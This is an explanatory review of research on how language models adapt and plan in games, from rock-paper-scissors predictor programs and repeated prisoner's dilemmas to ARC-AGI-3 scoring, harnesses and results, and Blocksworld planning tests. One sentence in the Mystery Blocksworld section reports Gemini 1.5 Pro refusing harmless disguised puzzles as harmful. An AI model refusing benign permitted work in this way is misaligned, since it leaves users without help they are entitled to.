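Win rates can show that a player adapts but not how. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for short programs that could predict each player's next move from the game so far. They used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves programs by trial and selection. The search started from a program that gave rock, paper and scissors equal probability. Gemini 2.5 Flash proposed changes to the code, and the system fitted each new program's adjustable numbers to the recorded games. Programs scored well if they gave high probability to the player's actual moves and had simple code. Wang and colleagues then picked, for people and for each model, the simplest program that predicted almost as well as the best one on games not used in the search.

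All five programs have two main parts. One is a table of action values, which records how well each move has done. For people, the Gemini models and GPT 5.1, the table has 27 entries, one for each combination of the player's last move, the opponent's last move and the move being considered. For GPT OSS 120B, it has three entries, one per move.

The other part is an opponent model, a running estimate of what the opponent will do next. In the programs for people and GPT OSS 120B, this is three numbers for how often the opponent has played rock, paper and scissors. The Gemini programs use a 3×3 table of how often each move follows each possible previous move. GPT 5.1's program uses a 3×3×3 table of what follows each pair of moves.

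For example, a 3×3 table might look like this after 22 rounds:

| Opponent's move | Followed by rock | Followed by paper | Followed by scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Paper | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Scissors | 6 | 0 | 1 |

The opponent has just played rock. After its previous rocks, it played paper six times out of seven and rock once. Scissors beats paper and loses to rock, so its expected payoff is 3 × 6/7 − 1 × 1/7, or about 2.4 points. The expected payoff is about 0.4 for paper and −0.9 for rock, so scissors is the best move. The one-dimensional model would be almost useless here, because this opponent has played rock eight times and the other two moves seven times each.

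This is planning in its most limited form, because it looks only one round ahead.

The programs predicted moves better than a standard formula for human learning in games, and at least as well as a neural network trained for the purpose. A program evolved for any one of the Gemini models or GPT 5.1 also predicted the others' moves well. Predictions were worse when the program evolved for people was used on the models, or the reverse.

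### Do bigger opponent models explain the wins?

Wang and colleagues suggest that the stronger language models win more because they keep more detailed models of their opponents. They also say that the programs are hypotheses about how the players choose, and that good predictions support these hypotheses but don't prove them. The details of the programs give a reason to doubt that more detailed opponent models explain the wins.

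The stronger models had their largest advantage over people against bots 5 and 6. These bots choose each move based on their own last move and whether it won, so the choice depends on both players' last moves. The opponent models in the Gemini and GPT 5.1 programs record only the bot's moves, so they can't fully capture such a rule. The 27-entry value table does include both players' moves. Through model-free learning, it could learn to favor scissors after the player plays rock and the bot plays paper, for instance, without predicting the bot's next move. This would be enough to beat bots 1 to 6 but not bot 7, whose rule depends on one move further back. The stronger models likewise succeeded against bots 1 to 6 and failed against bot 7.

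The human program has a value table of the same size, so the table can't explain the gap either. But the programs update it differently. After each round, the human program changes only the value of the move the player made. The models' programs also change the values of the other two moves, and the Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1 programs do this by calculating what each would have earned. Learning about three moves per round could account for faster adaptation. It also requires some knowledge of the rules, so it isn't purely model-free.

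The search may also have favoured familiar ideas. Its prompt asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to draw on the scientific literature as an expert in behavioural game theory, where value tables and opponent models are common. Wang and colleagues checked the best programs at many levels of complexity for people and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They found value tables in nearly all and opponent models in most of those that predicted well, but Gemini 2.5 Flash had proposed all of these programs too. The predictions also left much of the behaviour unexplained. The program predicting Gemini 2.5 Flash's play typically gave the model's actual move a probability of about 0.49, compared with 0.33 for guessing.

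Changing the payoffs during a game, as in the example of the two doors, would better distinguish a forecast from a stored value. If a tie suddenly became worth 5 points, a player using the 3×3 table above would switch from scissors to paper at once, but a player with only stored values would not. Wang and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash with every payoff multiplied by ten, and its program still predicted fairly well (0.46). But multiplying every payoff by ten doesn't change which move is best, so this test can't make that distinction.

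None of the five programs plans more than one round ahead. Their value tables average immediate rewards and include nothing for the positions a move might lead to. Planning ten rounds ahead would do no better against the fixed-rule bots, because a good reply is available in every round, whatever happened before. Wins against these bots therefore aren't evidence of the lookahead of several moves that helps in a game like four-in-a-row.

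Cognitive hierarchy theory sorts players by how deeply they reason about each other. All five programs and bots 8 to 15 are level-1 players, which model the opponent but assume that the opponent doesn't model them. If someone has been repeating rock, such a bot expects rock and plays paper. A level-1 player can notice the run of papers and switch to scissors. A level-2 player would have expected the paper because of its own run of rocks, and could also work out when the bot's record would lead it to change its move.

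Nobody did well against the hardest adaptive bots, which fits the level-1 description. Brockbank and Vul point out in *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents* that people had to notice and break their own patterns just to avoid losing. Still, a search that favours simple code could miss level-2 reasoning that a player used only occasionally.

### Older models and a fixed habit

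Earlier models were much worse at this. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?*, tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in ten-round games. The models' opponents repeated one move, cycled through two or three moves, copied or countered the model's last move, or played one move 70% of the time. GPT-3 performed at about chance level even against an opponent that never changed its move. GPT-4 picked up some patterns and became more confident as the evidence grew, but missed many others. In a different game, the models sometimes formed a belief about the opponent and then ignored or changed it when they acted.

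Wang and colleagues attribute the difference from their results to progress between generations of models. They are probably right, but their games were also 30 times as long, and a player in a ten-round game sees a three-move cycle only about three times.

Newer models didn't always adapt either. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, tested six models from 2024 and early 2025 and found that many had a rigid habit after losing. They tended to switch to the move that their own last move would have beaten, often more than 60% of the time. A model that lost with rock, for example, would switch to scissors, which beats the paper it had just lost to. The habit amounts to assuming that the opponent will repeat its move.

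Zheng and colleagues then had the models play 50-round games against two bots, each of which followed its rule 80% of the time after a win or a loss. When the first bot wins, it repeats its move. When the second wins, it switches to the move it just beat. If a bot's paper beats a model's rock and the model plays scissors next, the first bot plays paper again and loses, while the second switches to rock and wins.

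The habit alone, without any learning, should therefore tend to win against the first bot and lose to the second. This is what happened on average, as the players' wins minus the bot's wins show:

| Player | Against the bot that repeats after winning | Against the bot that switches after winning |
|---|---|---|
| People | +2.0 | +6.4 |
| Average of the six models | +4.5 | −6.4 |
| GPT-4o | +12.3 | −6.3 |
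| DeepSeek-V3 | −3.7 | −5.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| o1 (reasoning) | +5.3 | −6.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | +7.0 | −20.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | +6.0 | +0.7 |

The second column makes it more likely that most of the models just had a habit that happened to suit the first bot, although the first column alone would suggest that they were better than people at exploiting an opponent. People changed their play, repeating winning moves over 20 percentage points more often against the second bot, which usually repeats its move after losing, than against the first.

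Each model played each bot only three times, so the individual scores are uncertain. But reasoning gave no clear advantage, and DeepSeek-R1 had the worst result. Wang and colleagues tested newer reasoning models, which played for longer and saw every earlier round in the prompt, whereas Zheng and colleagues describe a prompt with the "recent action history". Any of these differences could explain why the newer models adapted better.

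### Games where cooperation can pay later

Against a fixed-rule bot, a player can play optimally by considering one round at a time. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player may do better by considering how a move will affect the other player later. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 and four other models of its time in ten-round games. Each player got 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the other got nothing. Defecting always earns more in the current round, so a player who wants points has a reason to cooperate only if cooperating now makes the other player cooperate later.

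GPT-4's play against three scripted opponents exactly matched grim trigger, a simple rule of cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting for the rest of the game. It never defected against a player that always cooperated. It defected in every round but the first against a player that always defected and against one that defected once and then cooperated.

GPT-4's refusal to cooperate again after a defection raised its score against the player that defected only once. It earned 90 points, whereas returning to cooperation immediately would have earned 72. But against the player that always cooperated, GPT-4 earned 80 points when it could have earned 100. It cooperated even in the tenth round, when there was no future cooperation to protect and a player comparing its own payoffs would have defected. A preference for a high joint score could explain this cooperation, but not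 the refusal to resume cooperating after a single defection. Akata and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may lack backward induction, which means planning from the end of the game backward.

They also tested a coordination game called the battle of the sexes. Two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. If they choose the same event, the person who prefers it gets 10 points and the other gets 7. If they choose different events, neither gets anything. People who play this repeatedly often alternate between the two events.

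When its partner alternated between the two events, GPT-4 chose its own favourite in every round. The two met only half the time, so GPT-4 earned 50 points instead of the 85 it would have earned by alternating too. It had enough information to do better, because when Akata and colleagues asked it to predict its partner's next choice, it got the pattern right from round 5 onwards. When it observed two other players in the same game, it predicted the pattern correctly from round 3.

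GPT-4 could thus predict its partner but didn't use the prediction. The set-up may have made this harder, since the 2023 preprint specifies that models answered with a single token, which left no room to write out a prediction before choosing. Akata and colleagues then changed the prompt so that GPT-4 predicted the other player's move before choosing its own. It then began alternating in round 5 and met its partner in 80% of rounds. GPT-4 could already predict its partner well enough, and the new prompt made it use the prediction when choosing, much as Hao and colleagues' search program did for LLaMA-33B.

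The change also helped in games with people. Among 195 participants, those who played the battle of the sexes with the version that predicted first coordinated more often and scored higher. In the prisoner's dilemma, joint cooperation rose slightly but scores didn't differ. *Position* (2024), a critique of tests of how well language models understand other minds, similarly separates how well a model predicts its partner from how well it acts, scoring each in rock-paper-scissors and both of these games.

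The wording of the prompt could also change how models played. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it resumed cooperating after a defection. This could have been a sensible inference about the other player's future moves or a familiar association between mistakes and forgiveness.

In a cleaner comparison, Zheng and colleagues described a one-round prisoner's dilemma in two ways, as lasting one round or as continuing after each round with a probability of zero. The two descriptions are equivalent, and people cooperated about 10% of the time under the first and 9% under the second. The six models cooperated 16% of the time under the first and 33% under the second, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 37.5% to 100%. When the chance of continuing rose from 50% to 75%, people's cooperation rose from 27% to 38%, while the models' stayed at about 38%. On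 average, the models seem to have responded to the mention of future rounds rather than to how likely those rounds were, which is what heuristic response matching would produce.

The reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 almost never cooperated, however long the game was likely to last. Defecting maximises a player's own score in a single round, but it is less obviously right when the game has a 75% chance of continuing after each round and so lasts four rounds on average. In this version, mutual cooperation gave each player 65 points per round and mutual defection 35, while a lone defector got 100. Against a partner using grim trigger, constant cooperation would score 260 points on average and constant defection 205. Defection is still better against a partner that always defects, so whether the models played badly depends on what they could expect from their partners. They may also have been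 repeating the textbook answer to the prisoner's dilemma, which is that a rational player defects.

Li and Shirado (2025) similarly found that reasoning models cooperated less than models without extended reasoning across six economic games. In repeated games, groups with more reasoning models also earned less. Lower cooperation by reasoning models is therefore not, by itself, evidence that they plan further ahead. The lower group earnings don't prove that the models ignored later rounds either, because a player can gain from defecting even when the group loses.

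## Exploring games without instructions

In rock-paper-scissors, a model knows the rules from its training and only has to learn about its opponent. It can rely much less on stored knowledge in a game nobody has described to it, where it must find out what the buttons do and what counts as winning. In March 2026, the best language models could hardly play such games. By September, one model was finishing nearly all of them in fewer moves than a typical person.

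### Why new games make a good test

Ying and colleagues object to most earlier uses of games to test AI. The programs that mastered Go, StarCraft and Atari games practised over millions or billions of steps, so their results show how well they finally played but are little evidence of how quickly they could work out a new game. Later benchmarks often changed the starting positions or the graphics but kept the rules and the objective. Ying and colleagues want games whose rules or goals are hidden at the start or change during play.

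They use Bayes' rule to describe how a player builds a world model of such a game:

P(Ω | e) ∝ P(e | Ω) P(Ω)

Ω is a possible world model of the game and e is what the player has observed. P(Ω) is how likely that model seemed before those observations, P(e | Ω) is how likely the observations would be if the model were true, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The values of P(Ω) come from general knowledge, such as how objects usually move or what other games are like.

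Suppose a player sees coloured blocks above a small square. The player thinks the game is 80% likely to be a version of Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball at bricks, and 20% likely to be a puzzle about matching keys. The player makes a move, and the square, which would be the ball in Breakout, stays where it is. If that would happen 10% of the time in Breakout and 90% of the time in a key puzzle, Breakout now has a weight of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and the key puzzle has a weight of 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The probability of the key puzzle has risen from 20% to 0.18 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 69%.

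A good planner would start from a resemblance to a familiar game and stop acting on it when the results contradict it. It would also choose moves whose results differ depending on which explanation of the game is right. This is exploration in the sense used for bandits, except that the planner is learning how the game works as well as which moves are rewarded.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The ARC Prize Foundation built a similar benchmark and released it in March 2026. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, is also one of Ying's co-authors. The technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 games, each with several levels. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens between moves, so reaction speed doesn't matter.

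The prompt tells a model that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to submit an action. It doesn't explain what the keys do or what counts as winning. The first level is easy and serves as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned with new mechanics.

The designers tried to remove anything a player could know from culture. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and no conventions such as green for "go". They do rely on basic ideas about objects, geometry, physics and things that pursue goals.

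The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as the two separate solutions combined. For example, if each separate solution took 100 lines, the limit for the joint program would be 100 lines. The designers also wanted random play to win a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, though they allowed a higher rate on tutorial levels.

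Only 25 of the games are public. Models play another 55, the semi-private set, through the companies' servers for the official scores. The last 55 are for the open competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics.

### How the scoring works

Each level's score depends on how many actions people needed (h) and how many the model needed (a):

score = (h / a)²

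If people needed 10 actions and the model needed 100, the model scores (10/100)², or 1%. If it needed 20, it scores 25%. Only actions in the game count, so reasoning between moves doesn't lower the score, however long it takes.

In an official run, the model that needed 100 actions would actually earn nothing. To limit costs, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, or 50 in this case. The lowest possible score for a finished level is therefore about 4%.

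Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the total and the last for 5/15. A model that finishes only the first level, using twice as many actions as people, gets 0.25/15 for the game, or 1.7%. A model can therefore finish a few opening levels and still average below 1%. A model could score 63% by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than people used, so the score isn't the share of games solved.

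The human number comes from ten members of the public who played each game at a test centre in San Francisco. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level, so its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that a typical person solved them all. Participants received $5 for each game they solved, which gave them a reason to finish quickly but no reason to use fewer actions.

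ARC Prize revised the scoring soon after the launch. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the human number in March came from the second-best of the ten players, and a level's score couldn't exceed 100%. The technical report of 20 April instead uses the upper median among the people who finished the level, for example the third-best of four or five. It also lets a very efficient level earn up to 115%, though the total for a game still can't exceed 100%. (The report's formula caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow 132%, so the formula and the text disagree.)

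The new human baseline is easier to match. If five people finished a level in 10, 14, 20, 25 and 40 actions, a model that took 40 would have scored 12% under the March rule and 25% under the April one. Claude Opus 4.6's published launch score rose from 0.25% to 0.50%, while GPT 5.4's fell from 0.26% to 0.20%. A more generous rule can't lower a score, so something else must also have changed. Under either version, every model scored 0.5% or less at launch.

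### From below 1% to 100%

These are the main scores on the semi-private games, apart from a test OpenAI ran in July outside the official set-up. The third column gives the harness, the software that controls what information is carried over from one move to the next.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT 5.4, Grok-4.20 | Official | 0.1% to 0.5% |
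| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Official | 30.2% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | Standard | 49.8% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | 70.3% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | Standard | 81.2% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | Provider Adapter | 97.5% |
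| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider Adapter | 100% |

ARC Prize's *Results* lists the 100% for GPT-6.2 under 17 November. It doesn't name the harness, but its 99.95% for GPT-6 matches the Provider Adapter score. The comparison of the two harnesses comes from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, the foundation's 4 December report on the results.

In the open competition, whose results came out the same day, teams could design a system specially for these games, but it had to run offline and they had to publish it. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. According to the runner-up's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, the runner-up finished 1.40 points behind in a field of 4,923 teams. These scores show what people can build for the benchmark, so they are weaker evidence of how a general model adapts to an unfamiliar game.

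An earlier contest is more useful for interpreting low scores. In the summer of 2025, Tufa Labs won a preview competition with 12.58% on three hidden games, using a small image-processing network that learned which actions would change the picture. The runner-up, with 6.71%, kept a map of the screens it had seen. ARC Prize describes both as informed searches that tried as many actions as possible, hoping to hit a winning combination. The preview scores aren't directly comparable with later ones, but they show that a player can make some progress in these games without knowing the goal. Matching people's action counts on level after level this way would be much harder, because every wasted move lowers the score.

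### What GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 got wrong

The models that came soon after the launch did no better than the first group. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines how they failed, using 160 recorded runs on the public games and the models' written reasoning.

The most common problem was that a model identified what an action did but not how it fitted into the game. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern shown at the top left. Opus 4.7 had identified the key that rotated the bucket by its fourth step and the key that applied the paint by its sixth. But it never combined the two into a plan to turn the bucket the right way and then dip it, and it scored 0%. Similarly, GPT-4 could list which rooms in a maze were connected but failed to find a route through them.

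The models also mistook new games for old ones, among them Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong. In ls20, a game about key combinations, GPT-5.5 decided it might be playing Breakout. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* quotes it describing "bricks at the top and a paddle" and suggesting that the central object was the ball. GPT-5.5 then used its moves on actions that would make sense in Breakout and didn't give up the comparison when they failed, which makes this the clearest example of heuristic response matching in the study.

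Finally, success on one level could make the next one harder. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions using the false theory that a click teleported its character. The game is about matching shapes and pushing, but the first level could be completed without understanding this. On the second level, Opus kept clicking on targets to fill them and never recovered. A model-free learner would do much the same, because it repeats actions that were followed by a reward. But Opus also had an explicit theory of what the click did, so it may have been planning carefully with a false world model, which can look the same as repeating what worked.

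In another game, ar25, Opus quickly recognized that objects moved in mirror image and cleared the first level. On the second, it discovered that the mirror line could move, but then invented rules about punching holes. GPT-5.5 also noticed the mirroring, but kept suggesting that the game might be Tetris, Frogger, Pong or the Tower of Hanoi. According to ARC Prize, Opus compressed what it saw into a confident but wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 had difficulty compressing it at all.

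These diagnoses call for some caution. ARC Prize wrote a correct strategy for each game and had AI coding tools compare the models' reasoning with it, and then a person checked the findings. GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the normal test, so its traces come from a separate mode that asked for more explicit descriptions of how it understood the game. That request may well have encouraged it to name familiar games. A model's written theory also may not be what produced its moves. The long runs of moves that fit a wrong theory make it plausible that the theory guided them, but can't prove it.

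### Astra's written rules

The next models wrote about the games differently. When Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, it translated some games into algebra and came up with equations for reflections, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports. ARC Prize hadn't seen a model do this before.

An equation like this is useful because it covers cases the player hasn't tried. If a mirror is at column m, an object at column x is reflected at column 2m − x. With the mirror at column 30, an object at column 22 is reflected at column 38. If the mirror moves to column 33, the reflection moves to column 44. A player with the equation can work this out without making a move, while a player who had only memorised column 38 as the right answer would have to start again.

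In September, GPT-6 Astra regularly used this kind of notation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes its ability to turn unfamiliar games into compact symbolic world models as a key part of its behaviour. Astra wrote the mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the current state and plan actions.

In a made-up example for cd82, such notes would need a rule for each key (one turns the bucket, the other paints the side that the bucket's position selects), the bucket's current position, and the target pattern. The player could then test sequences of turning and painting on paper and discard those that don't produce the target. Opus 4.7 had observed both rules by its sixth step but didn't combine them with the goal.

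If Astra uses its notes in this way, they meet the definition of a world model, because Astra uses them to predict the result of an action and to choose it. Astra would also be a planner in the full sense, not just the one-round sense of the rock-paper-scissors programs, since a level can require a long sequence of moves before any win.

The action counts support this reading. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Those counts include the moves used to find out how the game works, so Astra can't have been trying everything and keeping what worked. It must have learned a lot from each move or already had a good idea of what the game was likely to be.

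That second possibility matters because a player who has seen many similar games needs fewer experiments. A player can also take few actions but think a lot between them. At its high reasoning setting, Astra's run with the adapter cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. The benchmark doesn't penalize this thinking. That is a sensible choice for studying planning, which would happen between moves.

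### What the harness changes

Astra's scores on the same games differ by 37 points between the two harnesses, using the best setting for each. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between moves, in a form outsiders can't read, and uses compaction, which replaces older parts of a long conversation with a summary.

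In July, ARC Prize tested GPT-5.6 Sol with a harness that discarded the model's reasoning after every action, and the model scored 7.8%. OpenAI ran it again with its reasoning kept and with compaction, which condenses the earlier record, and reported 38.3%. Compaction is needed because a full record of a game soon fills the model's prompt. A single screen has 4,096 cells, so a hundred screens have more than 400,000.

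Forgetting lowers a model's score because the model has to repeat tests. Suppose it works out what a key does but doesn't write it down, and later has to press the key again to check. If people need 20 actions for a level and the model needs 20 plus 10 repeated tests, it scores (20/30)², or 44%. If it also forgets its plan halfway through, it may not finish the level at all.

Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning effort fit this explanation:

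| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning per move helped a great deal with the Standard harness but made almost no difference with the adapter, where scores were so close to 100% that they could barely improve. Perhaps the model used some of the extra reasoning under the Standard harness to reconstruct what it had already worked out. More effort also made the runs cheaper under both harnesses. Under the Standard harness, the cost fell from about $48,000 at medium effort to $26,000 at maximum because Astra needed fewer actions.

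Like Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol had its reasoning kept and its history summarised in OpenAI's test, but it scored 62 points lower. Under the harness that kept less, the gap between the two models was 55 points. The two pairs of tests may not match in every detail, but these gaps are far too large to come from the harness alone. The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, therefore overstates the harness's role. It is more accurate to say that Astra could learn the games and that the Standard harness often made it lose what it had learned.

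ARC Prize had good reason to be suspicious of harnesses, since a person who knows the games can build the answers into the software. In an early test that seemed to show this danger, ARC Prize had researchers build harnesses while working with three public games (ls20, ft09 and vc33), then tried them on the rest of the public set. One from Duke University let the model write code to search its record of past moves. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game TR87, but the score on another game, BP35, was 0% with or without it. ARC Prize concluded that specially engineered harnesses don't carry over to games their designers haven't seen.

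The example doesn't fully support that conclusion. The Decoder's launch article describes the first game, TR87, as a known one, but it isn't among the three games the researchers had worked with. If they hadn't seen it, the harness worked on one new game and failed on another. The result also shows that Opus 4.6, which scored 0.5% overall, could play at least one of these games well when given a way to search its own history. By December, Alexis Fox and colleagues, who built the Duke harness, had won first place in the competition's paper track for this approach, according to Faisal.

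Extra software doesn't always help, however. One prize-winning entry at the competition's first milestone used OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, and ARC Prize notes that the entry's best run had all the extra software switched off.

In July, Chollet ruled out harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He said general settings that any customer can use are acceptable if the tester reports them along with the cost. Retained reasoning and compaction are acceptable by this standard, since neither contains any information about the games.

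Results from models that keep their earlier reasoning arguably count as evidence of in-context adaptation, because that reasoning is part of the context in the same way as the earlier screens are. People playing these games also remember what they were thinking a minute ago, and we don't consider that outside help. Removing a model's reasoning after every move tests whether it can manage with a poor memory, which is useful to know but doesn't show whether it can learn a game. In July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* raised the possibility that the low scores would disappear once models had better memory or understood unfamiliar games better. Both memory and understanding turned out to affect the scores.

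The Standard harness is still better for studying how a model plays. The model's knowledge of earlier moves has to pass through notes that researchers can read, unless the model can work it out again from the current screen. The adapter hides the reasoning that connects one move to the next. Its scores are the highest, and so the strongest evidence that a model can learn an unfamiliar game, but they come with less evidence of how the model does it.

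### How unfamiliar are the games?

All of this assumes the games are new to the models. The games in the private sets probably are, but models may no longer find their style unfamiliar. Companies have been able to study the public games since March, and they could generate thousands of similar ones for training. ARC Prize suspects something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, which use static puzzles. When Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think solved one of these puzzles, its reasoning used the benchmark's code for colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned the benchmark.

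A model trained on thousands of similar games would have learned many mechanics, such as mirrors, keys and pushable blocks. It could recognise most of a new game from the first few screens and would then need few experiments. Some of this would be matching, but to finish a level that combines a mirror with two other mechanics, the model would still have to work out which moves lead to the goal.

Results on another set of unfamiliar games give some idea of how much such training might explain. Guanghan Ning keeps Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games, and tested Claude Opus 5 on it in July. Opus 5 had scored 30% on ARC-AGI-3, compared with about 20% for Anthropic's Fable models. On Witness it scored 43.4, a statistical tie with Fable 5 and with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but by far less than it had on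 ARC-AGI-3.

In one Witness game, built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, so it must have recognised them from the opening screen rather than learned them from the results of its actions. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning said this pattern fits training on data from the same genre, though the benchmark can't show what data Anthropic used.

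Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, replied that the first game may not have tested novelty and that the second could be an isolated setback. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games, despite being far behind overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 did improve across Witness as a whole, only much less than on ARC-AGI-3. He expects progress on unfamiliar games to follow the same pattern as programming tests, where companies first trained for the best-known benchmarks and the models then gradually improved at a much wider range of tasks.

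Kamradt is right that two games are too few to show how general the improvement was. But the first shows that even a precise, correct statement of the rules isn't enough to show that a model learned them by playing. We also need to know when the model stated the rules and what it does if they change. ARC-AGI-3 can't fully test this, because its games have fixed, deterministic rules. If two keys in cd82 exchanged their effects halfway through a level, a player relying on a recognised routine would keep pressing the old keys. A player using its notes to plan would see the bucket turn when it expected paint, correct the two rules, and keep the rest of the plan.

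## Planning problems with stated rules and disguised wording

A model that fails at an unfamiliar game, such as those in ARC-AGI-3, may plan well but never have found out what the buttons do. Researchers can rule this out by stating the rules in the prompt, including when each action is allowed and what it changes. The model then only has to find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. It usually writes the whole sequence at once, without feedback, so these tests mostly measure whether a model can plan at all. Versions with disguised wording also involve in-context adaptation, because the model has to use the meanings given in the prompt and ignore the ones it learned in training.

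### Blocksworld

The most common test is Blocksworld, the block-restacking exercise that Kambhampati's group gave to GPT-4. It has a table, some blocks and a hand that holds one block at a time. There are four actions:

| Action | When the player may take it |
|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is on the table, nothing is on X, and the hand is empty |
| Put down X | The hand holds X |
| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y, nothing is on X, and the hand is empty |
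| Stack X on Y | The hand holds X, and nothing is on Y |

Suppose block C is on block A, and block B is beside them on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The shortest plan has six actions: unstack C from A, put down C, pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, and stack A on B.

A player who starts with the first half of the goal can move C out of the way and stack A on B, but then has to take A off again before B can go on C. The player can avoid this mistake by predicting the result of each order.

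A program can check a plan by carrying it out on a simulated table. The checker in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) tests whether every line is a proper action, whether its conditions hold after all the earlier actions, and whether the final arrangement meets the goal. A plan that fails any of these tests scores zero. If the plan above left out "put down C", the checker would reject it at "pick up B" because the hand would still hold C. Under the standard rules, the paper's own three-block illustration contains a similar mistake, because it stacks a block that the hand hasn't picked up. The checker accepts any plan that works, so a model doesn't have to reproduce a particular answer.

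### The same problem in disguise

*PlanBench* (2022), a collection of planning tests from Kambhampati's group, includes a version called Mystery Blocksworld that replaces the familiar words with unrelated ones. This is the three-block problem in both wordings:

| | Plain | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Start | C is on A. A and B are on the table. Nothing is on B or C. The hand is empty. | C craves A. Planet A, planet B. Province B, province C. Harmony. |
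| Goal | A is on B. B is on C. | A craves B. B craves C. |
| Action 1 | Unstack C from A | Feast C from A |
| Action 2 | Put down C | Succumb C |
| Action 3 | Pick up B | Attack B |
| Action 4 | Stack B on C | Overcome B from C |
| Action 5 | Pick up A | Attack A |
| Action 6 | Stack A on B | Overcome A from B |

The prompt states the rules in the same disguised vocabulary. In the wording that *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reproduces, the rule for picking up a block becomes a rule for attacking an object. A player can attack an object only if "province" and "planet" are true of it and "harmony" is true. Afterwards, "pain" is true of the object and the other three facts are false.

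A planner that works from the stated rules would treat both versions as the same problem. Some tests replace the disguised wording with random strings, which also removes the misleading meanings. Those meanings can strongly affect how a model responds. For example, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer the disguised problems on the grounds that doing so would be harmful.

### From 1 problem in 600 to most of them

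In *PlanBench*'s first tests, even GPT-4 fell short on most kinds of problem. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) later tested many models on 600 problems with three to five blocks. The table shows how many problems each model solved without a worked example in the prompt. The o1 models were OpenAI's first reasoning models.

| Model | Plain | Unrelated words | Random strings |
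|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 5 | – |
| o1-mini | 340 | 115 | 21 |
| o1-preview | 587 | 317 | 224 |

Fast Downward, an ordinary planning program, solved all 600 in every version, taking about an eighth of a second each.

Although o1-preview was far ahead of earlier models, it did badly on longer problems. It solved only 26 of 110 plainly worded problems with 6 to 20 blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 actions. Valmeekam and colleagues also made 100 goals impossible by adding a contradictory condition. The model recognised 27 of these as impossible and wrote complete plans for 54.

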